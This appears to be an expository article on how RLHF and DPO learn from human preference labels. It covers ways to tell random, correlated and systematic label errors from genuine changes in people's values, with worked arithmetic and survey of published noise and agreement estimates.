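# Testing AI alignment against noisy human labels, and telling label noise from value change

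## How AI systems learn from human choices, and four ways the labels can mislead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the language models behind chat assistants, on people's judgments of the systems' answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and records which one is better. A developer collects many such records and trains the system to give the kind of answers people chose. The method is useful for aims that nobody can write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone or a sensible refusal, but the system's behavior then depends on the quality of the records. People misread, get tired and hurry. They share habits of judgment that have little to do with the answer they are judging. Over months, what they want from an answer may also change. A developer would like to keep the mistakes and habits out of the system and will often want it to reflect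 real changes in what people want, but these can be hard to tell apart in the data.

Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* describes RLHF as one part of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Developers also train models on examples of good answers and, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result, reward them for correct answers. This last method has grown fast, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

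### From a choice to a trained system

The person who compares the answers is an annotator, and the record of the choice is a preference label. To turn labels into something a computer can optimise, developers assume that every response y to a request x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the response with the higher score wins more often. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person chooses y over y′ to

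P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a request changes no probability, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes.

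Suppose annotators choose between a concise and a detailed answer to the same question, and they truly prefer the concise one with probability 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the concise answer then scores higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

The developer cannot observe these scores and trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the quantity

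−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

as small as possible on average over all the labels. Each label raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and has the most effect where the current scores have the order wrong. For a single pair that many annotators have compared, the best fit lies where σ(score difference) equals the share of labels for the concise answer. A share of 0.8 therefore yields a lead of 1.39 whatever produced that share, and this is where label errors get in.

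The last step trains the policy, the system that will answer users. Training raises the expected reward, less a penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy under training, π₀ is the starting policy, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number λ sets the price of departure; other papers write it as β or τ. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is accurate only on responses that resemble the ones it saw in training, and a policy without the penalty can drift away from them or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The problem has an exact solution:

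π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So the optimal policy is proportional to the starting policy times exp(r/λ).

If the starting policy gives only the concise and the detailed answer, each half the time, then the optimal policy at λ = 1 answers concisely 80 percent of the time. Halving λ squares the odds, from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and raises the concise share to 94 percent. At λ = 0.1, the odds exceed a million to one. A four-to-one preference among people can therefore lead the system to give the preferred answer almost every time, though real training only approximates this optimum.

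Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not need a separate reward model. It solves the formula above for the reward, which equals λ log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for both responses. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that a developer can minimise on the labels by adjusting the policy directly. The two methods lead to the same policy only under certain conditions, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines. Both methods use the labels as given, without checking whether they are accurate.

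### Four departures from the target

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that taking labels at face value assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers it where annotators disagree. The target preference is the choice a label should record, free of slips and passing influences. In the example, the target is a probability, so the one choice in five that goes to the detailed answer need not be a mistake. Both answers may have a good enough case that different considerations decide the choice on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading when a person picks one option in 75 percent of contexts. They treat this as a weak preference and consider training on it defensible. They distinguish it from answers given by people who hold no view and answers that depend on the wording or order of presentation, neither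 of which a count of choices reveals.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) separates the target from the error by treating the error as a second step. The annotator first forms a choice according to the Bradley-Terry model, and an error occurs when some outside factor then reverses the label.

Suppose annotators label the concise-or-detailed choice 1,000 times a month for a year, for a total of 12,000 labels. Without errors, about 9,600 labels would favor the concise answer, and chance would typically move that answer's yearly share by less than half a percentage point. The rates that follow are invented for illustration.

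**Independent noise** means label errors that are unrelated to one another and don't favour any kind of response, such as a misclick or a misread line. The flip rate is the share of labels that reverse the target preference. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the concise answer's share of the labels falls from 0.8 to 0.74 (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) in every month. Ten percent is a moderate guess, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates from 1.44 to 47.77 percent for public datasets. The concise answer still wins, but its fitted lead shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05.

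Collecting more labels will not recover the 0.8. Unless the target share is 0.5, reversals at a uniform rate pull the observed share towards 0.5, however large the dataset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) says that independent errors fade as the dataset grows, but that statement covers errors that centre on the target.

**Correlated noise** consists of errors that tend to go in the same direction within a session, a period or a group of annotators, but average out over a long enough time. Suppose deadlines make annotators impatient with long answers in some months, and slack makes them generous to long answers in others. Each month, independently of the others, the concise answer's share is either 0.9 or 0.7, with equal probability. The expected share for the year is still 0.8, but with only twelve months to average over, the yearly figure will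 typically miss by about three percentage points, about eight times as much as with independent labels.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of independent labels that would carry the same information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compute it by dividing the nominal number of labels by the Kish design effect from survey statistics, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of labels in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between labels within a cluster. With n = 1,000 and, in this example, ρ = 0.0625, the year's 12,000 labels carry as much information as about 190 independent ones.

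**Systematic error** favours one kind of response and does not average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the share of labels favouring a response as p₀ + fδ, where p₀ is the undisturbed probability, f the fraction of labels that come from disturbed conditions, and δ the shift under those conditions. If annotators mistake length for diligence in 30 percent of the labels, and this lowers a concise answer's chances there by 0.2, its overall share falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74. Another year of labels collected under the same conditions would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate at 0.74. The shift occurs even if annotators err independently; correlation only makes its size harder to estimate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on strain, and suggest that annotators under sustained distress may come to reward responses that validate feelings immediately and without reservation.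 They present this as a hypothesis to test, with illustrative values for f and δ, and direct evidence from preference labelling is still scarce.

**Value change** is a lasting change in the target preference itself, which the technical literature often calls preference drift. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) represent it by making the reward depend on time, so the probability of choosing y over y′ at time t is σ(r(x, y, t) − r(x, y′, t)). They list causes including new information, social influence and a change in the population that supplies the labels. A change in population can shift the average preference even if no individual changes their mind. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that preferences drift even while people are labelling.

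Suppose that in November, the people in the example start using the assistant for decisions they must justify to others. They now want reasons, so the probability that they prefer the concise answer drops from 0.8 to 0.44 and stays there. Ten months at 0.8 and two at 0.44 average 0.74. No annotator has made an error, but a reward model that treats the whole year's labels alike scores the concise answer 1.05 higher than the detailed one, even though most people now prefer the detailed one.

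| Departure | Concise share, month by month | Concise share, whole year | Target in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Independent noise | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Correlated noise | 0.90 or 0.70 | about 0.80, give or take 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Systematic error | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Value change | 0.80 to October, then 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Three different causes produce the same yearly share, and so the same fitted reward for this pair. Correlated noise can come close to that share by chance, since three high months and nine low ones give 0.75. Dates help to some extent because they reveal the break in November, although a smaller lasting fall would look much like another low month until enough time had passed. Son and colleagues observe that when a training method doesn't use dates, changed preferences appear as label noise.

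The labels' dates do not help separate independent noise from systematic error, because both leave the share steady at 0.74. Comparing a concise and a detailed answer that annotators find equally good does separate them. Random reversals leave the share choosing the concise answer at 0.5, while the same lean towards length lowers it to 0.44. But it is hard to know beforehand that the two answers are equally good.

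### Where a single error comes from

The four kinds describe how errors combine over a whole dataset. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from the single label and borrow their model from survey research and psychological testing. They split the error that annotator i makes on item j at occasion t into three parts:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

The first part, β, is the difficulty of the item. For example, even a careful reader cannot be sure whether the bird or the cage talks in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". The second, ρ, is the annotator's stable tendency. For example, one annotator without medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D wrong on both occasions, while a colleague gets it right on both. The third, σ (not the logistic function, which is often written with the same symbol), is situational noise, as when a tired annotator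 misjudges a claim about Venus that they had judged correctly before. The three add up on a hidden scale, and a logistic or similar function converts the sum into the probability of a correct label.

An annotator comparing the concise and the detailed answer may pick the wrong one because the request doesn't indicate how much the user wants to know, because this annotator always rewards length, or because it is the end of a long shift. How such errors combine depends on whether other labels share them. Situational noise, such as fatigue, is independent if each annotator tires separately but correlated if a whole team works late in the same week. Stable tendencies, such as rewarding length, partly cancel out in a mixed pool of annotators but become systematic error in a pool that shares them. The model doesn't cover value change because it treats the true answer as fixed over time.

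Chew and colleagues let the true answer differ between annotators by adding a term for each person's stable reading of an item. They used 500 language-inference items, in which an annotator decides whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labelled the items and, two months later, judged the pooled labels and explanations. With the group's consensus as the truth, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). With each annotator's own later verdict as the truth, the variation between items fell to 0.05 and the variation between annotators rose to 1.19. How much of the error is attributed to items rather than annotators therefore depends on whose answer the analysis treats as right. The study had only four annotators, and sentence inference has a firmer standard of correctness than a choice between two styles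 of answer, so these figures are not reliable estimates for preference labels.

### What a robustness test has to ask

A test of whether a training method copes with imperfect labels must check whether the system ignores the label changes it should ignore and follows those it should follow.

A developer can easily keep label noise out of a policy or keep the policy up to date with people's preferences, but doing both is harder. If the developer freezes the reward model in January, later moods, deadlines and misclicks can't affect the policy, but by December it is giving concise answers to people who want detail. If the developer instead retrains each month on that month's labels alone, the policy adapts to the new preference in November. But in a year of correlated noise, the same procedure produces an estimated share that swings between 0.9 and 0.7 even though nobody's preference has changed.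 Averaging over more months reduces the swings but delays the response to a real change.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied a similar pair of checks to human annotators' ratings of how harmful various prompts are. They tested whether two prompts with the same meaning got about the same rating, and whether a plainly more dangerous prompt got a higher rating than a milder one. An annotator who rates every prompt 50 passes the first check but fails the second.

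Son and colleagues used a similar design to test training methods. They simulated drift by switching the reward model that supplied the labels. Their method, which gives older labels less weight, beat ordinary DPO when preferences drifted and matched it when they did not. However, data without drift pose only a mild version of the first question. A harder version would include a swing that looks like the start of a lasting change and then fades. The test also requires someone to have decided which changes the system should follow, and it is impossible to determine from the labels whether a change of judgment is legitimate.

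## How much noise human preference labels contain

Published estimates of the error in preference data range from under 2 percent to nearly 50 percent. Much of that spread arises because researchers compare the labels with different things: an expert's verdict, another annotator's label, the same person's answer on another day, or a trained model's prediction. None of these comparisons measures the flip rate exactly, because nobody can observe the target preference directly.

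### Disagreement with a model

The widest range comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which gives estimates for five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
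| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |

These noise estimates are the share of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a software library that searches datasets for suspect labels. Cleanlab flags a label when a model's predicted probabilities contradict it strongly enough. No human judges the label a second time, so the estimates are not measured flip rates. If they were, SHP's labels would be little better than random and HelpSteer's would be nearly clean.

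A flag can therefore indicate either a bad label or a weak model. A model that had learned nothing about people's choices would contradict about half of them, however careful the annotators were, and SHP's figure is close to half. The estimate can also be too low. If annotators consistently reward length, the model learns to predict that longer responses win, and Cleanlab is unlikely to flag the labels that favor them.

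The datasets also differ in what the reward model has to predict. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers converted an existing score, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, into a yes-or-no label by splitting at the median. On HelpSteer, then, the model only has to predict whether a response scored above the median. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won, and a winner may be a poor answer that beat a worse one. That is harder to predict, especially for the reward models in this work, which score one response at a time. The gap between 4 and 39 percent may be due more to this difference than to how carefully people labelled.

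### Agreement between annotators

A more common check is to have several people label the same pair. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests the social intelligence of language models, all three annotators agreed on 39.2 percent of the samples.

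The second group looks much less reliable, but its annotators had four answers to choose from, so they had more ways to differ. A chance-corrected score allows for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the research reports, chance agreement is about 50 percent, and the chance-corrected score is 0.43. In *SocialArena*, two of the three annotators agreed on another 52.5 percent of the samples, so a randomly chosen pair of annotators agreed about 57 percent of the time. If guesses are spread evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25 percent and the corrected score is 0.42. After correcting for chance, the two groups agreed about equally well. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) advises researchers to use chance-corrected scores instead of raw percentages.

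We can estimate a flip rate from agreement if we also assume that every pair has one right answer and that each annotator independently reverses it with probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 71.4 percent agreement implies that e is about 17 percent. If the experts wanted different things from a report, some of that 17 percent is not error. Their corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts, which is consistent with either differences in taste or harder comparisons in the arts.

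Expert disagreement also limits what a comparison with experts can establish, since an annotator who contradicts one expert may well agree with another. The report-writing study treats 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound on how well any model can predict such labels, but this is too low. A model that always predicted the majority verdict would match about 86 percent of the individual labels, because it would match all three labels in the unanimous cases and two of the three in the rest.

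In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had new annotators judge a sample of HH-RLHF again to find out why some labels were unreliable. Some labels were mistakes. In one example, a user who had been offered board games as a date idea asked for other activities, and the original annotator chose a response that kept talking about board games over one that proposed dancing, hiking and cooking. But where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, Yeh and colleagues attributed 28 percent of the cases to subjective questions, 29 percent to different criteria and 37 percent to different thresholds for the same criterion, which leaves about 6 percent for all other causes, including mistakes.

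They also found pairs in which both responses were bad, often because both gave harmful advice or false information. The original annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick one. These labels enter the training data like any other, although the annotator may have had no preference.

Labels can be inaccurate even when annotators agree. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80 percent of the time and language models more than 90 percent. The models may make fewer mistakes, or they may share the same biases. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did, but they put a show of funny home videos in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

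Pooling labels also fails to remove biases that most annotators share. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people judge advertising in chatbot answers, researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each. The two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.97 or 0.98 depending on whether the advertisements carried a label, which shows that individual errors had largely cancelled out. But a shared bias would have appeared in both halves, so the high reliability doesn't rule one out.

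### The same person, three days later

Asking the same person the same question twice separates their own inconsistency from disagreement between people. Opinion researchers have long used this test. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on some political issues, people's answers months apart were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets can't support the same test, because annotators rarely judge the same output twice.

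In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, participants supplied questions they had once put to ChatGPT and compared two new answers to each. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to the participant's stored memories and one without. They chose from options ranging from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

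| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The remaining 32 percent is an upper limit on outright reversals, because a move to "about the same" also counts as a change.

Test-retest agreement cannot distinguish a firm preference reported with errors from a weak preference reported without them. Leaving ties aside, suppose each participant had a fixed favourite in every pair and reversed it by mistake with probability e on each occasion. Agreement of 68 percent then implies that e is 20 percent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But someone who makes no mistakes and whose target preference is a probability of 0.8, as in the earlier example of the concise answer, would also repeat their choice 68 percent of the time.

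The sample is small. If the 75 repeats were independent, the overall rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. But they came from ten people, and a correlation of only 0.1 between one person's repeats would reduce the effective sample size to about 45 and widen the margin to 14 points. The rates for strong and slight preferences differ by 15 points, with a standard error of about 11, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The Bradley-Terry model does predict a difference in this direction, since a slight preference suggests nearly equal scores. The researchers acted on the difference by dropping slight preferences from their reward model's training and test data, which left 291 pairs.

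It's also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary labelling. A language model had selected pairs of answers that differed greatly, which should make choices easier to repeat. But participants were judging answers to their own questions, and someone's reason for asking may no longer apply after three days.

Annotators were much more consistent on a different task. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), they rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw some pairs again in reversed order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This standard is more lenient than the memory study's, which counted a one-point move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a change. Judging how similar two texts are may also be easier than deciding which one to prefer. Yet the same annotators agreed only modestly with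 one another (a chance-corrected score of 0.37 for overall similarity). Since they were consistent with their own earlier ratings, they probably disagreed because they held different standards.

Researchers have also asked people the same moral questions more than once, such as which patient should receive a kidney, but such evidence remains rare for routine preference labelling. To collect it, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. By their calculation, a 5 percent repeat rate would add only $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random but too few to rank careful annotators, because a measured consistency of 80 percent would have a margin of error of nearly 18 percentage points.

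### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues had no planned repeats to work with, so they searched two existing datasets for near-repeats. PRISM contains scores that about 1,500 people in 75 countries gave to chatbot responses. PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings by 100 people of how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

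Ghafouri and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's paired scores. If such differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32 percent of them exceed one standard deviation however consistent the annotators are, so a rate of 36 percent is weak evidence of noise by itself. The very large gaps are better evidence. When the researchers measured each gap in a wider selection of pairs against the annotator's own standard deviation, they found gaps of at least two standard deviations in 21 percent of PRISM pairs and 15 percent of PluriHarms pairs, compared with about 5 percent under a bell curve.

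The method also depends on both items in a pair giving the annotator the same thing to judge, and often they did not. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the others, the annotator had scored different answers differently, as a rater should. The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. It was 20 percent in this set, but 55 percent in a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs with the same similarity cutoff.

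When Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases with the same prompt, response and model, 44 remained, and some of these are hard to explain as anything but noise. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44, the annotator had no real view to express. Because they selected these cases for their conflicting scores, the sample can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

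Many prompts in PluriHarms differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven variants of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected at most two from each set. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of those pairs equivalent. They expected one prompt to score higher in each of the other four, and they classified about 106 of the 240 flagged gaps as being in the expected direction.

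The three equivalent pairs give a cleaner estimate. There, 16.7 percent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, but the pairs behaved differently:

| Equivalent pair | Average harm ratings | Gaps above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

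For the security question, individuals moved in both directions and the average hardly changed, as one would expect from independent noise. For the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points. Either the wording pushed many people the same way or they noticed a difference in danger that the researchers had missed. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

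They then asked whether inconsistent annotators also reach different verdicts, using another measure of consistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the ratio of how much a person's ratings varied within a theme to how much they varied in random groups of that person's ratings. The half of annotators with the lower ratios, meaning more consistent ratings within themes, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half.

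To see how inconsistent annotators would affect a dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. Their detailed results show 17 flips out of 150 when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The published percentage seems to add the two together, in which case the filter alone would change 11.3 percent of verdicts.

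Even the lower figure matters, because removing the inconsistent annotators raised the average. If their labels had scattered randomly around everyone else's judgments, removing them would have made the averages steadier without moving them. A reward model trained on everyone's labels would learn a more permissive standard than one trained on the consistent half. A developer could not easily screen for the problem in advance, since demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

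This would suggest systematic error only if the inconsistent annotators were making errors. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so someone who rates every prompt about self-harm 90 counts as consistent, while someone who rates a request for help differently from a request for methods counts as less consistent but may be the more careful reader. The two halves may be applying different standards. PluriHarms also consists mostly of borderline prompts, where a modest shift in ratings is enough to cross the line at 50, so a filter would probably flip fewer verdicts in ordinary data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

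### When disagreement is information

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as noise. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotation errors from "human label variation". Errors come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and better training and clearer guidelines can reduce them. Variation reflects real ambiguity or differing values. They argue that this variation is worth preserving for its own sake, and that reducing several people's labels to one consensus label destroys it. They compare this unfavourably with courts, which issue one binding ruling but keep the dissenting opinions on record.

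A 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, found disagreement in more than 30 percent of examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If the figures were exactly 30 and 25 percent, error would explain the disagreement in 7.5 percent of all examples. A developer who treated all disagreement as noise would put that figure at 30 percent, four times as high.

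Li and colleagues looked for the values behind the disagreement in PluriHarms. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while men and people with more education or more liberal politics tended to rate them as less harmful. These patterns are real but small. Annotators' traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the analysis allowed traits to interact, whereas features of the prompts explained 27 percent. Li and colleagues also adapted AI safety models to individual annotators, and these models predicted harm judgments significantly better than unadapted ones. This is stronger evidence that the disagreement is not just noise, because the improvement would be hard to achieve if people differed only by accident.

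How much disagreement to accept depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale from those with a visible answer, such as counting how often a name occurs, to those that draw on people's beliefs and experience, such as identifying sexist language. Any disagreement on the first kind is error, but they expect reasonable people to differ on the second. Most preference labels belong near the second end. Kraus and Kroll add that even there, some disagreement comes from fatigue and unclear instructions, so a researcher can't assume all of it is meaningful.

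The usual measurements respond to these causes in different ways:

| Measurement | Independent slips | Stable differences between people | A lean that everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | lower it | lower it | can raise it |
| Test-retest agreement | lower it | do not affect it | can raise it |
| Match between halves of the pooled labels | lower it less as labels accumulate | lower it less as more people take part | appears in both halves |
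| Disagreement with a model | raise it | raise it, unless the model knows who is judging | mostly escapes notice |
| Disagreement with experts | raise it | raise it | raises it, unless the experts share the lean |

Measuring both agreement between people and test-retest agreement can separate slips from stable differences between people. If everyone had the same preferences and erred independently at the same rate, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agrees with themselves. If people agree with each other less often than with themselves on the same comparisons, that points to differences between them. The published figures can't be compared this way, because the 68 percent from the memory study and the 71.4 percent from the report-writing study come from different people doing different tasks.

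Even a stable disagreement between annotators may not reflect different values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who read "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each would label the same way on a retest, but their labels would conflict even if they wanted the same things from an assistant. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical check of whether particular items work differently for different groups. Clearer instructions would fix the problem, whereas a real difference in values might call for a system that adapts to its users.

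## What independent label errors do to a reward model, and how training can correct for them

Label errors that don't favour any kind of response lower a reward model's confidence, but up to a point they don't change which of two answers it ranks higher. A flip rate of 20 percent is reasonable for calculating the size of the effect, since the memory study's retest figures were compatible with it.

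### The effect of a uniform flip rate

Let p be the target probability of choosing the concise answer over the detailed one, and let e be the flip rate, the same for every pair. Correct labels contribute (1 − e)p to the concise answer's observed share q, and reversed labels contribute e(1 − p):

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, q is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. The fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. Its sign survives, because subtracting one half from both sides gives

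q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

As long as e is below 0.5, q is on the same side of 0.5 as p, and the reward model still scores the concise answer higher. At e = 0.5, each label is equally likely to favor either answer, and above that the reward model scores the concise answer lower.

Label errors shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, because q can never exceed 1 − e. For a nearly even pair, the gap shrinks to about 1 − 2e of its true size, here 0.6. For a 99 percent preference, it shrinks from 4.60 to 1.35, and for a 95 percent preference, from 2.94 to 1.21. The learned gap is therefore almost the same whether nearly everyone prefers an answer or only a large majority does.

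Flips also make each label less informative. Fisher information is the standard measure of how quickly an estimate tightens as data accumulate. For an estimate of the reward gap, an error-free label carries information p(1 − p), and a label that may be flipped carries

(1 − 2e)² · p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)).

For an evenly matched pair, p and q are both 0.5 and the second quantity is exactly (1 − 2e)² times the first. At e = 0.2 that factor is 0.36, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.36) for the same precision.

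| Flip rate | Observed share when the target is 0.80 | Fitted reward gap | Labels needed for an even pair, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.49 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 25 |

The effect is again worse for lopsided pairs. At a flip rate of 20 percent, measuring the gap takes 3.8 times as many labels as it would without flips when p is 0.8, and 46 times as many when p is 0.99. A 99 percent preference differs from a 95 percent one only in how often labelers dissent, and at this flip rate most dissenting labels are errors. All these figures assume the developer knows the flip rate and allows for it.

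Random flips also make the labels inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer the detailed answer to a third, rambling answer with probability 0.8. The true gap between the concise and rambling answers is then 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. With 20 percent flips, the gap between each pair of neighbouring answers appears as 0.75, so the gap between the concise and rambling answers should be 1.51. But the concise answer wins only 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.76 of its comparisons with the rambling one, which corresponds to a gap of 1.18. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't match all three gaps. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit places neighbouring answers 0.65 apart, which is too little for them, and the concise and rambling answers 1.30 apart, which is too much.

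This misfit can even reverse the order of two answers that annotators never compare directly. Suppose answer A truly scores 4.6 more than D, B scores 2 more than C, and C scores 2 more than D, so A is better than B by 0.6. Annotators compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, and a fifth of the labels are flipped. A's fitted lead over D is 1.35. B's fitted lead over C and C's over D are each about 0.99, which puts B 1.97 above D, so the reward model ranks B above A. More labels on the same three pairs wouldn't change this. The example is extreme, because a real reward model also learns from similar answers elsewhere in the data, but it shows that the reassuring result about signs covers only pairs that annotators compare directly.

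### Where random errors do more damage

The calculation describes what happens on average over many labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied how many labels that takes. Their theory covers a simplified case with two clusters of prompts, one where people prefer a given response and one where they prefer its opposite. Training lasts a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. They prove that the error on new pairs stays close to zero as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows. The number of labels this requires grows at least as fast as

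1 / (γ²(1 − 2e)²),

leaving aside logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tightly the prompts cluster. The flip rate enters through the same (1 − 2e)² as in the information calculation, so going from 20 to 40 percent flips multiplies the requirement by nine. Loosely clustered data raise it further.

Im and Li tested this by training language models on statements that do or do not express a given trait, with up to half the labels flipped. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the average internal representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart for a trait concerning unusual bargains and 5.1 apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy began its steady decline at a higher flip rate for the better-separated trait. Two competent answers to the same request are probably harder to separate than statements with opposite meanings, so ordinary preference data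 may tolerate less noise than that trait did.

Flip rates that depend on the item also distort the relative sizes of the fitted reward gaps. Suppose two pairs have the same target preference of 0.8, but annotators misjudge the first 5 percent of the time and the second 35 percent of the time. The average flip rate is still 20 percent, but the fitted gaps are 1.21 and 0.36. The first gap is more than three times as large, although people care equally about both differences. If annotators misjudge some kinds of pair more than half the time, the model learns those preferences backwards, however low the average flip rate is.

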